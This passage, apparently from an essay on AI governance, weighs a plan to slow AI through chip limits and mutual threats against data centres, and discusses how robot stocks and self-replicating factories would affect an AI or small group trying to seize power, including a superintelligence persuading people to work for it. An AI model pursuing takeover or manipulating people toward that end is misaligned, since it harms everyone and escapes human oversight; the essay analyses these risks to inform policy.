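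Plan A's defenders can reply that most of its delay comes during takeoff, when AI is as good as the best human experts but people can still contain it. People would then have years to study such systems, and could put billions of copies to work on making later AI trustworthy.

To deter cheating, the plan relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres. Forethought doubts that this would work, because detection might take days and a government that had been cheated would have to sacrifice its own data centres too. It leans towards stopping the building of new chips and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but few would agree to destroy chips they already had. The main drawback is that AI may be easier to supervise when it improves by getting larger, since a large model can do its reasoning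 in readable text. Better software can also leak to secret projects.

If the supply of chips were fixed while AI software kept improving, robots would benefit from the better software, and their factories would no longer compete with chip plants for builders and machinery. But the limited supply of chips would restrict how many robots could rely on large models in data centres.

### More robots to seize

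A longer window also means that more robots exist when superintelligence arrives. An AI that tried to take control of a world without robots would need people to run the mines, power stations and chip plants, but it might not need them if there were billions of robots. A reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* gives this as one reason to prefer powerful AI early, before there are robots in every home and army. Robots could also help a small group of people seize power, because the group would need fewer workers and soldiers to cooperate.

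If an AI started with fewer robots, people could have years to resist it. If automated factories copied themselves about once a year, as Forethought estimates, an AI that started with a million robots would need about ten years to reach a billion. A superintelligence could probably shorten that time by inventing better machines or persuading people to work for it, so a small robot stock offers only partial protection.

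Rapid growth could also upset the balance of power between countries. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows 150 per cent a year and a Chinese one that grows 100 per cent. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times as large relative to the Chinese one as it was at the start, enough for America to crush China.

Plan A deals with both dangers by keeping each country's robots and chip factories in zones that the other can easily destroy. This strengthens Forethought's doubt, because carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Investors would also worry, since a 5 per cent yearly chance that a foreign government bombs a factory is as strong a reason not to buy it as a 5 per cent yearly chance that a jump in capability makes it worthless.

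The plan would also share the gains from AI by letting many companies in many countries reach the frontier. The hoped-for gains in Astral Codex Ten include a cure for cancer by 2035 and enough wealth to satisfy everyone. People who benefit from a deal have less reason to break it, though a government that expected to rule the world might break it anyway.

Robots are much more dangerous above the higher bar, where industry can grow without human labour and replace its own machines. If people still made the motors, gears and chips, a few million warehouse robots would be little use to an AI or a dictator, because they would wear out within years without new parts. Governments that wanted the benefits of a long window with less of this risk could let firms sell as many useful robots as they liked, while keeping people in charge of the few factories that make essential robot parts.
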